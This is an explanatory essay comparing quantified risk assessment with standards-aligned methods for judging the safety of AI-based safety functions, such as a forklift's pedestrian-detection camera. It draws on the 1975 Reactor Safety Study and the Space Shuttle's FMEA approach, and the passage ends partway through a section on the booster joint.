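# Quantified risk or standards-aligned methods: how to judge the safety of systems that rely on AI

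## Why safety engineers disagree about putting numbers on AI failures

Functional safety engineering deals with equipment that people rely on to prevent harm, such as a valve that opens before a pressure vessel bursts or a signalling system that keeps trains apart. Its main international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, dates from the late 1990s. Manufacturers now build some of this equipment around artificial intelligence, and safety engineers disagree about how to judge its safety. Some want an estimated probability of harm that a regulator can compare with a stated limit. Others rely on prescribed engineering practice, inspection and written argument, and doubt that anyone can reliably estimate how likely a trained model is to fail.

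Linde Material Handling's *Reverse Assist Camera*, made for forklift trucks, is a small example. Its AI software distinguishes people from other obstacles near the truck and warns the driver, and buyers can also have it slow the truck automatically. Hyster introduced a similar camera in 2025, which Transport Journal reports can detect pedestrians up to five metres away. Suppose a warehouse owner wants to remove the barrier between a walkway and a truck aisle, arguing that the camera will brake the truck whenever a person steps out. A regulator then has to decide whether the camera is dependable enough to replace the barrier, and what evidence would show that.

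### Risk, failure and integrity levels

Risk here means how likely a harm is combined with how severe it would be. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 start from the risk that a hazard would pose with no protection, then work out how much a protective measure must reduce it. In an example from IEC (2022), an unprotected hazard would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function is one defined protective action, such as opening a valve at a set pressure. To make the death 80 times rarer, or about one every 800 years, the function may fail no more than once in every 80 times it is needed. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) can therefore be at most 1/80, or 0.0125.

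IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL belongs to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the brake. Functions that act only now and then have a pfd band, while functions that act often or continuously have a band of dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the bands:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
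|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The IEC's example, at 0.0125, falls in SIL 1. People cross a busy aisle all day, so the forklift's automatic braking belongs in the hourly column. Even the lowest level in that column allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running.

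The disagreement over AI is about what sort of failure these figures cover. A random failure comes from physical wear or chance damage. Nobody can say when a given relay will fail, but a manufacturer who has watched thousands of them can say how many will fail in a year. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in specification, design, code, data or training, and it happens again whenever the same conditions trigger it. Any failure that is not a random hardware failure counts as systematic. In *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018), the software-dependability specialist Peter Ladkin quotes the standard's definitions along with a note that engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

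Systematic failures are common. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems and found that the primary cause was a mistake in the specification in 44% of cases, design and implementation in 15%, and changes made after the equipment entered service in 20%. The IEC's overview reproduces these results.

### The split inside IEC 61508

For hardware, the standard calls for calculation. Engineers combine measured failure rates for the parts according to how the parts connect. They then add an allowance for common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once, and compare the total with the SIL band.

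For software, the standard has tables that rate techniques at each SIL. In IEC (1997), the final draft of the first edition's software part, the ratings are highly recommended, recommended, neutral and positively not recommended. Design reviews are highly recommended at every level. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, is recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that the code meets its specification, has no recommendation at SIL 1 and is highly recommended only at SIL 4. A developer who skips a highly recommended technique must justify the omission and agree it with the assessor. The draft also warns that choosing techniques from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity.

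The guidance volume of the current edition, IEC (2010), covers both halves, with one annex that calculates probabilities of hardware failure and another that works through the software tables. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a white paper by the safety consultancy exida, traces the split to the standards committee's decision to include random failures in the probability analysis and leave out systematic ones. The committee reasoned that a design change could fix a systematic fault permanently.

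A label such as "SIL 2" means that the calculated failure rate of the electronics is below a limit, but for software it means only that the developers used techniques suited to that level. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, objected that the software part of the standard does not require developers to show that a program achieves the failure rate its SIL implies. He noted that a few companies had measured the quality of their own code over decades, but their results also reflected a particular corporate culture and a stable staff. He knew of no reliable figures that depended on the techniques alone. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British notice for the draft third edition, still describes techniques graded by level, although the scope now includes classes of AI technology.

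Calculations and records of the techniques used both serve as evidence in the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The developer writes the safety case, and the assessor looks for flaws in it.

### Why a trained model fits neither half

The hardware method handles the forklift camera's ordinary electronics well but is of little use for the trained model. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a model that no longer learns in use is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. The model also doesn't wear out. If it fails to recognise a person crouching behind a pallet, it will fail on that image every time, and so will a second truck with the same software.

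Pai shows that such a model can still have a probability of failure, because the situations it meets vary even though the model does not. Take every possible input, mark it 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, multiply each mark by the probability that the input occurs, and add up the results:

probability of failure = Σ (1 if the model is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × Pr(x)

The second factor is the operational profile, the mix of situations a system meets in use, with their frequencies. Suppose that a camera misses every crouching person and nobody else. In a warehouse where 2% of the people it meets are crouching, its pfd is 0.02. In another, where staff pick goods from low shelves and 20% are crouching, the same software has a pfd of 0.2. A figure for the camera means little until somebody has also described the warehouse. (Whether software failure can have a probability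 at all is an older dispute, which came up over the Sizewell B reactor.)

Pai applies this reasoning to a system similar to the forklift camera, an aircraft system that looks for "No Entry" signs on the airfield and alerts the crew. The safety assessment tolerates losing the alert once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, assigns the sign detector a share of that allowance, 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai halves this share because an average flight passes two such signs. The model's target therefore follows from the severity of the accident. Until then, civil aviation had set such targets only for hardware items, and Pai knew of no adequate earlier way to derive a model's performance requirements from them.

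The software half of the standard has a different problem, because its techniques assume that somebody wrote the program line by line to meet a specification. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) tested that assumption on the road-vehicle standard, which has similar graded tables. They judged that about 40% of its 34 techniques for individual software units do not apply to machine learning at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network. Other techniques, such as code walkthroughs, need adapting because a reviewer cannot follow millions of learned weights the way they can follow source code. Tests that look only at a component's inputs and outputs can be used unchanged.

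Even those tests need a statement of the right answer, which engineers cannot always specify in full. Salay and colleagues give the example of recognising a pedestrian. Engineers can write down fragments of a specification, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, but the rest of the concept comes from examples. Developers therefore use a training set in place of a specification, and the set never covers every case. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, met this problem while building a detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. They derived a requirement from their risk assessment that a forceful collision be "improbable", but could not turn it into definite performance requirements for the model. Instead, they defined the operating conditions, down to a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second,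 and improved the model in repeated rounds.

### The case for numbers

The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell makes the general case for quantified risk assessment, meaning any method that estimates the probability or frequency of harm and the uncertainty in that estimate. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) argues that qualitative methods have two serious defects, in that they do not allow a rational comparison of risks and do not treat dependencies systematically. Comparing risks matters to anyone with a budget. A warehouse owner who can afford either better lighting or a second camera needs to know which would prevent more injuries, and cannot tell if the risks they address are both rated "medium".

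Verbal ratings can also hide the fact that two safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose a driver and a camera each miss a pedestrian once in 100 encounters. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But a dark aisle makes people harder to see for both the driver and the camera. If the camera misses one in five of the pedestrians the driver overlooks, both fail once in 500 encounters (0.01 × 0.2), twenty times as often. An assessor who simply rates the driver and the camera "reliable" has no step that would reveal this. Combining the probabilities correctly requires the assessor to ask how often the second safeguard fails when the first has failed.

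Everybody can see when a number turns out to be wrong, whereas no accident can refute the statement that the developers carried out the recommended reviews. If a maker claims one miss in 10,000 encounters and the site records five in the first 1,000, the claim was wrong.

The weak point of quantified risk is the source of its numbers. When statistics are lacking, Paté-Cornell relies on Bayesian probability, which expresses a degree of belief based on all available information, including expert judgment. This lets analysts produce a figure for a system with no track record. She concedes that expert opinion is controversial and that some experts "may not even know what they do not know", and she wants analysts to disclose and discuss their sources.

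### The case for standards-aligned methods

Standards-aligned methods judge safety by prescribed practice, integrity levels, inspection and argument, without estimating a failure probability for the software or model. The best argument for them is that they look for causes. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that techniques that assume random failure do little to uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. A maker could know that a system misses one person in 1,000 without knowing that everyone it missed was crouching, or that the training images all came from one well-lit hall. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Such a system can score well on test pictures that share the same bias, and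 someone has to examine the data and the errors to find out why.

Advocates of this side disagree about some tools. Khlaaf rejects failure modes and effects analysis as unsuitable for AI. This hardware method lists how each part can fail and what happens as a result. Salay and colleagues thought it still applied because a learned component fails as other software does, by giving a wrong output for some input. Khlaaf and Salay's group agree that engineers have to reason about the whole system and its operating conditions.

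The other strong argument concerns honesty about evidence. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. Testers therefore need about 300,000 hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program meets the SIL 1 threshold of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. One truck running day and night would take 34 years, but a hundred trucks working 3,000 hours each would take one year, so a product that sells well could reach the target. It is hard because of the conditions that Ladkin (2011) lists in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*: the software must stay exactly the same throughout, the conditions of use must match those of the intended site, and somebody must detect every failure. A single software update during the year would reset the count to zero.

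Ladkin has argued against these methods for years. He finds no reliable evidence that following a prescribed process produces a program that rarely fails, because the result also depends on how well people do the work. The problem is worse for trained models, because many of the prescribed techniques do not apply to them.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Khlaaf's own framework rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, and its likelihood categories have numerical ranges. "Occasional," for example, means a probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten. But she rejects treating a model as a component with a measured failure rate. Paté-Cornell begins every analysis by listing failure scenarios, which largely means finding causes.

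### What "defensible" means

A safety judgment is defensible if it can withstand questioning by a regulator or another practitioner, who can check its evidence, assumptions and reasoning. It may still be wrong, but an outsider can find the mistake.

If the warehouse owner reports that the camera misses one person in 10,000, the regulator will ask how many encounters the figure is based on, in which warehouses, with which version of the software, and who decided what counted as a miss. If the figure is three engineers' estimate, it may still be useful, provided the owner presents it as their opinion and explains how they reached it. An owner who instead reports that the camera's software was developed to SIL 2 will similarly have to explain which of the listed techniques apply to a trained model, what replaced the others, and whether the training images included visitors in ordinary coats.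 The question about coats matters in practice because Linde optimised its camera for people in work clothes and protective clothing.

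## Nuclear reactors: the 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The accident that most worries engineers who license nuclear reactors is the melting of the reactor core. It happens too rarely for them to estimate its probability by counting, as a warehouse owner can count how often a camera misses someone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in October 1975. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the form of quantified risk assessment that breaks an accident into a chain or tree of events, gives each event a probability and combines the probabilities.

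Before the 1975 study, American regulators relied on fixed design rules. A designer listed the accidents that experts considered credible, such as the sudden rupture of a large coolant pipe or the loss of power from the grid, and had to show that the plant would survive each one. Designers could leave out a meteor strike, which was possible but not considered credible. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the NRC, calls this approach deterministic design. It is the nuclear industry's version of a standards-aligned method, in which an inspector checks that the plant has the required pumps and valves.

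The rules did not say how often to expect an accident that got past all the equipment, or how bad it would be. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 report to Congress estimated that a sudden loss of coolant, combined with failures of the emergency cooling and the containment building, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the mid-1960s it hired a contractor to produce a better estimate. As Bartel recounts, the contractor's estimates ranged from one accident in 100 million years to one in ten million billion years, which is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The commission attributed the error to common-cause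 failures and did not publish the work. When Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see it in 1970, the commission promised a new study instead.

### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down, because radioactive fragments in the fuel go on decaying. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel melts. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about sixty people who spent three years working out how this could happen at two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

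The Reactor Safety Study used event trees to work forwards from an initial failure. For a break in a large coolant pipe, the analysts asked whether the electric power stays on, whether the emergency cooling starts, whether the sprays and filters remove radioactive material from the air inside the building, and whether the containment building holds. These four yes-or-no questions give sixteen possible paths, and the probability of a path is the probability of the break multiplied by the probability of each answer along the way. The analysts deleted the many paths that are physically impossible, such as those in which the electric pumps run after the power has failed.

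For Surry, the team estimated that a large pipe would break about once in 10,000 reactor-years. They estimated that such a break, followed by the emergency system failing to inject water, would occur about twice in a million reactor-years, so injection would fail after roughly one such break in fifty. Part of that estimate came from the possibility that the flywheel of a main coolant pump could break up and throw a fragment into the injection system.

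There had been too few pipe breaks to observe a figure like one in fifty, so the team calculated it with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its causes. The study illustrates the method with the loss of electric power to the safety equipment. Alternating current drives the equipment, and direct current runs the controls that switch it on. Losing either one causes the failure, so the analyst adds their probabilities. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, the supply fails about twice in 1,000. The alternating current can come from the grid or from diesel generators on the site, and it fails only if both do, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If the grid were unavailable 2% of the time and the diesels 5%, and the two were independent, both would be unavailable 0.1% of the time, which is the one in 1,000 used above. The analyst keeps splitting each failure into its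 causes until every remaining item is something with recorded failures, such as a valve that sticks or an operator who misses a step.

American reactors had too short a history to supply most of those records, so the team borrowed failure rates from coal-fired power stations and chemical plants. For many of the borrowed rates, the top of the estimated range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges and recalculated the trees to find how uncertain the final answer was.

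### Why two pumps may be no better than one

A PRA produces very small numbers by multiplying probabilities, which is misleading here for the same reason as with the forklift's driver and camera. Suppose either of two pumps can cool the reactor alone, and each fails once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as faulty maintenance, which is Bartel's example of a common cause. The probability that a shared cause disables both pumps is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The probability that both fail independently is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total is about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from shared causes.

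Finally, suppose that every failure comes from a flaw in the design. The pumps seize whenever the water is above a certain temperature, and one demand in 100 brings water that hot. Both pumps then seize on the same demand, and the second has added nothing. Buying more pumps of the same kind does not help either:

| Cause of the failures | Two pumps both fail | Four pumps all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
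| One tenth from a cause shared by all | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A design flaw shared by all | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The record of a single pump would show one failure in 100 demands in all three cases, so it cannot show which row of the table applies. To find out, somebody has to watch the pumps together for a long time or take one apart to discover why it seizes. Systematic failure causes the same problem for any PRA that treats identical parts as independent. Identical copies of software are the extreme case, as British regulators found with the protection system at Sizewell B.

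Rasmussen's team described common causes of failure as the most uncertain area of their work. They looked for equipment that shared a power supply, tasks that one operator would perform on several systems, and valves that a crew would test on the same day. They also calculated how much difference an undiscovered common cause could make, and re-examined the systems where it would matter most. They reviewed whether selected safety equipment met its design specification, and raised the failure rates where it did not. These methods catch only causes that somebody thinks to look for, so the fault tree leaves out any flaw that no reviewer suspects.

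### What the study found

With 100 reactors running, which the NRC expected by about 1980, a chance of one in 20,000 per reactor per year meant one core melt somewhere in the country every 200 years on average. Most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, since the containment would hold back much of the radioactive material. The team put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more at one in 100 million per plant per year. In the executive summary, they compared these estimates with the risks of fires, dam failures and air crashes, and pointed out that a meteor was about as likely to kill 1,000 Americans as the 100 reactors were.

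The study's findings about where the risk came from were more useful than its comparison with meteors, which drew more attention. Designers and regulators had concentrated on the rupture of the largest pipes, the worst case in the deterministic rules. At Surry, breaks of that size contributed about three core melts per million reactor-years, while leaks from holes between half an inch and two inches across contributed about twenty. These small leaks were ten times as frequent as the large breaks, and the high-pressure pumps that had to deal with them were not much more dependable than the low-pressure pumps used for large breaks.

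The team also found a weakness in a pair of valves. Two valves in series separated the reactor's coolant, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from a cooling system built to withstand 600. If one valve stuck open, nobody could tell, and the plant would keep running with only the other in place. If that failed too, the coolant would burst the weaker pipes outside the containment building, giving radioactive material a direct path to the air. The team estimated the probability of this accident at about four in a million per year, and it was the main contributor to the risk of large releases. Testing each valve separately every month would cut the probability by a factor of about 20.

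### The Lewis review and the withdrawal

Members of Congress complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside experts to examine it under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The panel included earlier critics and defenders of the study. After a year's work, it concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) that it could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the stated uncertainty was too small.

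Their reasons were that the data were thin, that Rasmussen's team had used some plainly wrong statistical methods, and that nobody had found an adequate way to quantify common-cause failure. Paté-Cornell regards the reactors in early Navy submarines as the best evidence available to the designers of the first power plants, but Lewis's panel doubted that the Navy's 2,000 reactor-years were relevant to large commercial reactors. Other errors pushed the estimate upwards, because the team had often adopted the regulators' cautious assumptions and had given operators no credit for improvising.

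A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how a risk estimate can be too low or too high. It burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety, disabling systems that the designers had meant to be independent. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and their only supply of water to the reactor was a small pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. An analyst who ignored fires would have greatly underestimated the chance of such an accident, and one who ignored the operators' ingenuity would have overestimated the chance of a core melt once the fire had started.

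The panel's other main complaint was that the report was "inscrutable", because a reader could not follow a calculation from beginning to end. Outside experts therefore could not check it properly. The panel also found that the study's staff had dismissed some sound criticisms of the draft. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were.

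Yet the panel called the method itself sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely, especially to compare one accident sequence with another. Only one member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, questioned on the record whether anyone could apply the method well enough to be confident that the probability of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. The panel counted about 300 reactor-years in which the largest reactors had operated commercially without a core melt. By the arithmetic used earlier for the forklift, this record shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 100 per year. The study's figure was 200 times lower, and that difference depended entirely on the trees.

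In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting the panel's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff not to base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, and to review past licensing decisions that had relied on them. Newspapers reported this as a repudiation, although in the same statement the commission supported wider use of PRA and allowed the staff to use the estimates to compare designs.

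The nuclear industry thought the panel had been too harsh. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. The company had helped Rasmussen's team quantify the trees, so it was defending work it had contributed to. Even so, it judged the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, agreeing with the critics that the study had claimed more precision than it had.

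### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal cooling. An earlier maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant drained through the valve. The operators misread what was happening and turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. Little radioactive material escaped.

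A stuck valve is a small leak, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked above the large pipe break. Six months earlier, Lewis's panel had complained that the NRC was neglecting small leaks and human error in its research and regulation. The fixed rules had not helped, since they directed attention to the large break. But the team's trees did not contain the actual sequence of events. Bartel notes that the analysis of Surry, a plant of a different make, had no path on which operators switch off the pumps because they misread an instrument.

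The accident revived interest in PRA. The NRC paid for research on fires, earthquakes and human error, which the Lewis panel thought the 1975 study had handled badly. In 1990 the NRC published a new assessment of five plants, using 15 more years of data. The results were broadly similar, with somewhat lower risks. The commission kept its fixed rules in force, but in a 1995 policy statement it called for more use of PRA wherever methods and data allowed, "in a manner that complements the NRC's deterministic approach".

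Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in 1998, combines fixed requirements with risk estimates. It applies when a plant's owner wants to change something that the licence depends on, such as how often staff test a valve. The owner must show that the plant will still comply with the regulations, keep several layers of protection and retain adequate safety margins. The owner must also show that the estimated risk rises only slightly. An increase of less than one core-damage accident per million reactor-years counts as very small. A low risk estimate does not excuse the plant from the other conditions. NRC staff call this risk-informed regulation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found some mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five industries it examined, including aviation and finance.

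### How accurate and repeatable the numbers are

American power reactors have run for very roughly 4,000 reactor-years and had one core melt. At the study's estimated rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number would be 0.2, and the chance of at least one would be about 18%. This record is statistically compatible with the study's estimate, but also with any other true rate between about one in 700 and one in 160,000.

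The estimate looks worse against the world record. By the end of 2011, five power reactors had melted down in some 14,000 reactor-years, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, whereas the estimate predicted less than one in total. The comparison is not quite fair, since Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and never claimed to cover a Soviet design like Chernobyl's. A single tsunami also knocked out the power to all three Fukushima reactors, and counting their meltdowns as one accident gives a rate of about one per 5,000 reactor-years. A per-reactor probability leaves out this kind of common cause because it treats accidents at neighbouring reactors as independent.

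Testing the figure against events has therefore taken half a century, and the result is still vague. Regulators had to decide on licences long before then. Another way to test a method is to ask several teams to apply it to the same plant. Rasmussen's team admitted that two analysts would probably draw different fault trees for the same system, but expected the resulting probabilities to agree.

Around 1990 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had eleven teams assess the same ammonia plant, and their risk estimates varied widely. In a second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, which reported in 2002, seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage site. Their estimated frequencies for the same accident differed by orders of magnitude, and they also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. Since the site was the same, the differences came from the teams' data, assumptions and models.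 An official who received only one of the seven reports could not have known how much its results depended on which team wrote it.

### Whether the ranking survives

Defenders of PRA reply that its main use is to show a plant's managers which weakness to fix first, rather than to estimate the total risk. An error that inflates every estimate tenfold leaves the order unchanged. The Surry valves are evidence for this view. Lewis and colleagues reported that reactors with that arrangement had dealt with the problem by 1978, and this was worth doing whether the true probability was four in a million or forty in a million. The ASSURANCE teams that used probabilities also agreed well on which accidents mattered most, although they disagreed about the frequencies. Teams that ranked accidents by their consequences alone could reach a completely different order. Robert Budnitz, who had sat on the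 Lewis panel, said in 2015 that Rasmussen's team had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

The reply works when the errors affect every item alike, but not when they affect only one. Suppose a plant relies on the two pumps described earlier and on a single valve that fails once in 1,000 demands. An analyst who treats the pumps as independent calculates that they will fail together once in 10,000 demands and tells the managers to replace the valve. If the pumps share a design flaw, they fail together once in 100 demands, ten times as often as the valve, and the managers have spent money on the less likely failure.

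Omissions distort the order in the same way, since a cause missing from the tree ranks last. Lewis's panel doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the total. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American group critical of the industry's safety record, makes similar complaints about plant risk studies. It says analysts assumed that reactor vessels could not fail, although embrittled metal forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close, and that workers made fewer mistakes than operating records show. Reactor engineers can at least look for such gaps in drawings of a plant whose parts they chose themselves. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) doubt that this advantage will carry over to general-purpose AI, because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail.

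## The Space Shuttle: safety management without probabilities

While American reactor regulators were slowly taking up PRA, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) flew the Space Shuttle for five years with almost no use of probabilities. The Shuttle's reusable spacecraft, the orbiter, took off attached to a large fuel tank and two solid-fuel booster rockets. On 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the boosters. The orbiter Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. NASA had listed the joint among the parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and had formally agreed to fly with it.

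### Critical items and waivers

NASA relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), which a committee of outside engineers wrote at NASA's request, describes the procedure. The contractor for each part of the Shuttle listed every way each unit of hardware could fail and the worst effect each failure could have. A unit whose failure alone could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle was rated Criticality 1. A unit with a backup was rated 1R, for "redundant", if the failure of both could do the same. Units whose failure could end the mission early were rated 2 or 2R, and everything else was rated 3. All units except those rated 3 went on the Critical Items List.

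NASA's design rules required the Shuttle's subsystems to survive a failure safely, so a Criticality 1 item broke the rules. Engineers had to redesign the item or obtain a waiver, which was formal permission to fly with it. They supported the waiver request with a written "retention rationale". The struts of the main landing gear, for example, had no backup. The contractor's rationale was that a strut could absorb a worst-case landing without bending permanently, that it had passed a fatigue test with a fourfold margin on its working life, and that technicians looked it over between flights. After a nut failed in a drop test, the designers changed it to steel. An inspector could check all of this without learning how likely a strut was to collapse.

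Safety staff also wrote hazard analyses, which covered threats from the environment and the crew as well as from hardware. Any hazard that nobody could eliminate or control became an "accepted risk", which needed management's approval.

The National Research Council committee mainly objected that NASA formally treated every Criticality 1 and 1R item alike, however unlikely the failure. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports 2,369 critical items before the accident and 4,686 after NASA reviewed them, so senior managers had no formal way to tell which few deserved most of their time. The FMEAs also left out software, human error and the Shuttle's main structure. The committee thought the rationales were biased towards proving that a design was safe, and saw little effort to design the failures out. Exceptions had become routine elsewhere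 too, with managers waiving an average of two launch criteria per launch.

The booster joint shows what the method could find and what its limits were. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint. Engineers doubted that the second ring would seal after the joint flexed when the rocket fired, so the FMEA correctly rated the joint Criticality 1, with no effective backup. NASA's managers and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, still treated the second ring as a backup because it had held on some flights after the first one leaked. Inspectors had also found that hot gas had eroded the rings on several flights, but the committee concluded that this evidence reached the joint's retention rationale and the pre-launch reviews too late and too weakly to affect them.

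### Why NASA had stopped calculating

NASA had tried probabilities in the 1960s, at the start of the Apollo programme. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the analysts used deliberately cautious failure rates for each subsystem, which produced alarmingly low chances of success. For example, if a spacecraft has 100 essential subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 flights, about one flight in 100 will fail. If each team cautiously reports one in 1,000 instead, the calculated rate rises to almost one in ten. The Apollo flights went much better than estimated, and managers concluded that the method was useless.

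NASA's own guide to PRA introduces the story with "legend has it", so the details may have been embellished. But several NASA employees told the committee that the agency had decided early in Apollo not to base decisions on numerical probabilities, and Boyer (2018), a NASA presentation, dates the return of quantified risk to the years after Challenger. NASA also had other reasons to keep the decision in place. A full PRA looked expensive, many at NASA thought Bayesian probability too subjective to trust, and its engineers were used to safety factors, such as building a part to carry twice the expected load. A safety factor of two makes a part safer, but it does not correspond to any particular failure probability, and the same factor can mean quite different risks in two systems.

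People at NASA still quoted probabilities. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, figures such as one failure in 100,000 flights circulated with little justification. When NASA commissioned a few small risk studies of the Shuttle, it told the analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data, including an estimate of one in 100,000 for booster failure. The studies therefore put the chance of losing the vehicle at one in several thousand.

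### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

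Estimates for the main engines alone varied just as widely. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said one in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said one in 300. The Marshall engineers' managers said one in 100,000, and an independent consultant said one or two in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate from test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, with only three of the failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess came to one in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems.

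The officer responsible for safety at the launch range counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid rocket launches, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature design, and that great care might bring it below one in 100, but not to one in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the count covered rockets without crews, and that crewed flight had a different philosophy, in which engineers used judgment instead of numerical probability. Feynman asked why, in that case, the managers' figure was so far from the engineers' judgment.

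The Shuttle's early record was too short to show whether the managers were right. By the arithmetic used earlier for the forklift and the reactors, 24 flights without a loss show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about one in eight per flight. NASA lost two vehicles in the 135 flights before the Shuttle retired in 2011. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

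The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts applied their mature risk model to the early flights and estimated a risk of around one in ten per flight, compared with about one in 90 for the last flights. At one in ten, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been about 8%, so NASA had been lucky. The retrospective estimate comes from a model that its builders corrected after two accidents, and nobody had that hindsight in 1981.

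### Putting a probability on a design flaw

The flaw in the booster joint was systematic, since every booster had the same joint. As with the forklift camera, analysts could still estimate the probability that the joint would fail, because conditions varied from flight to flight.

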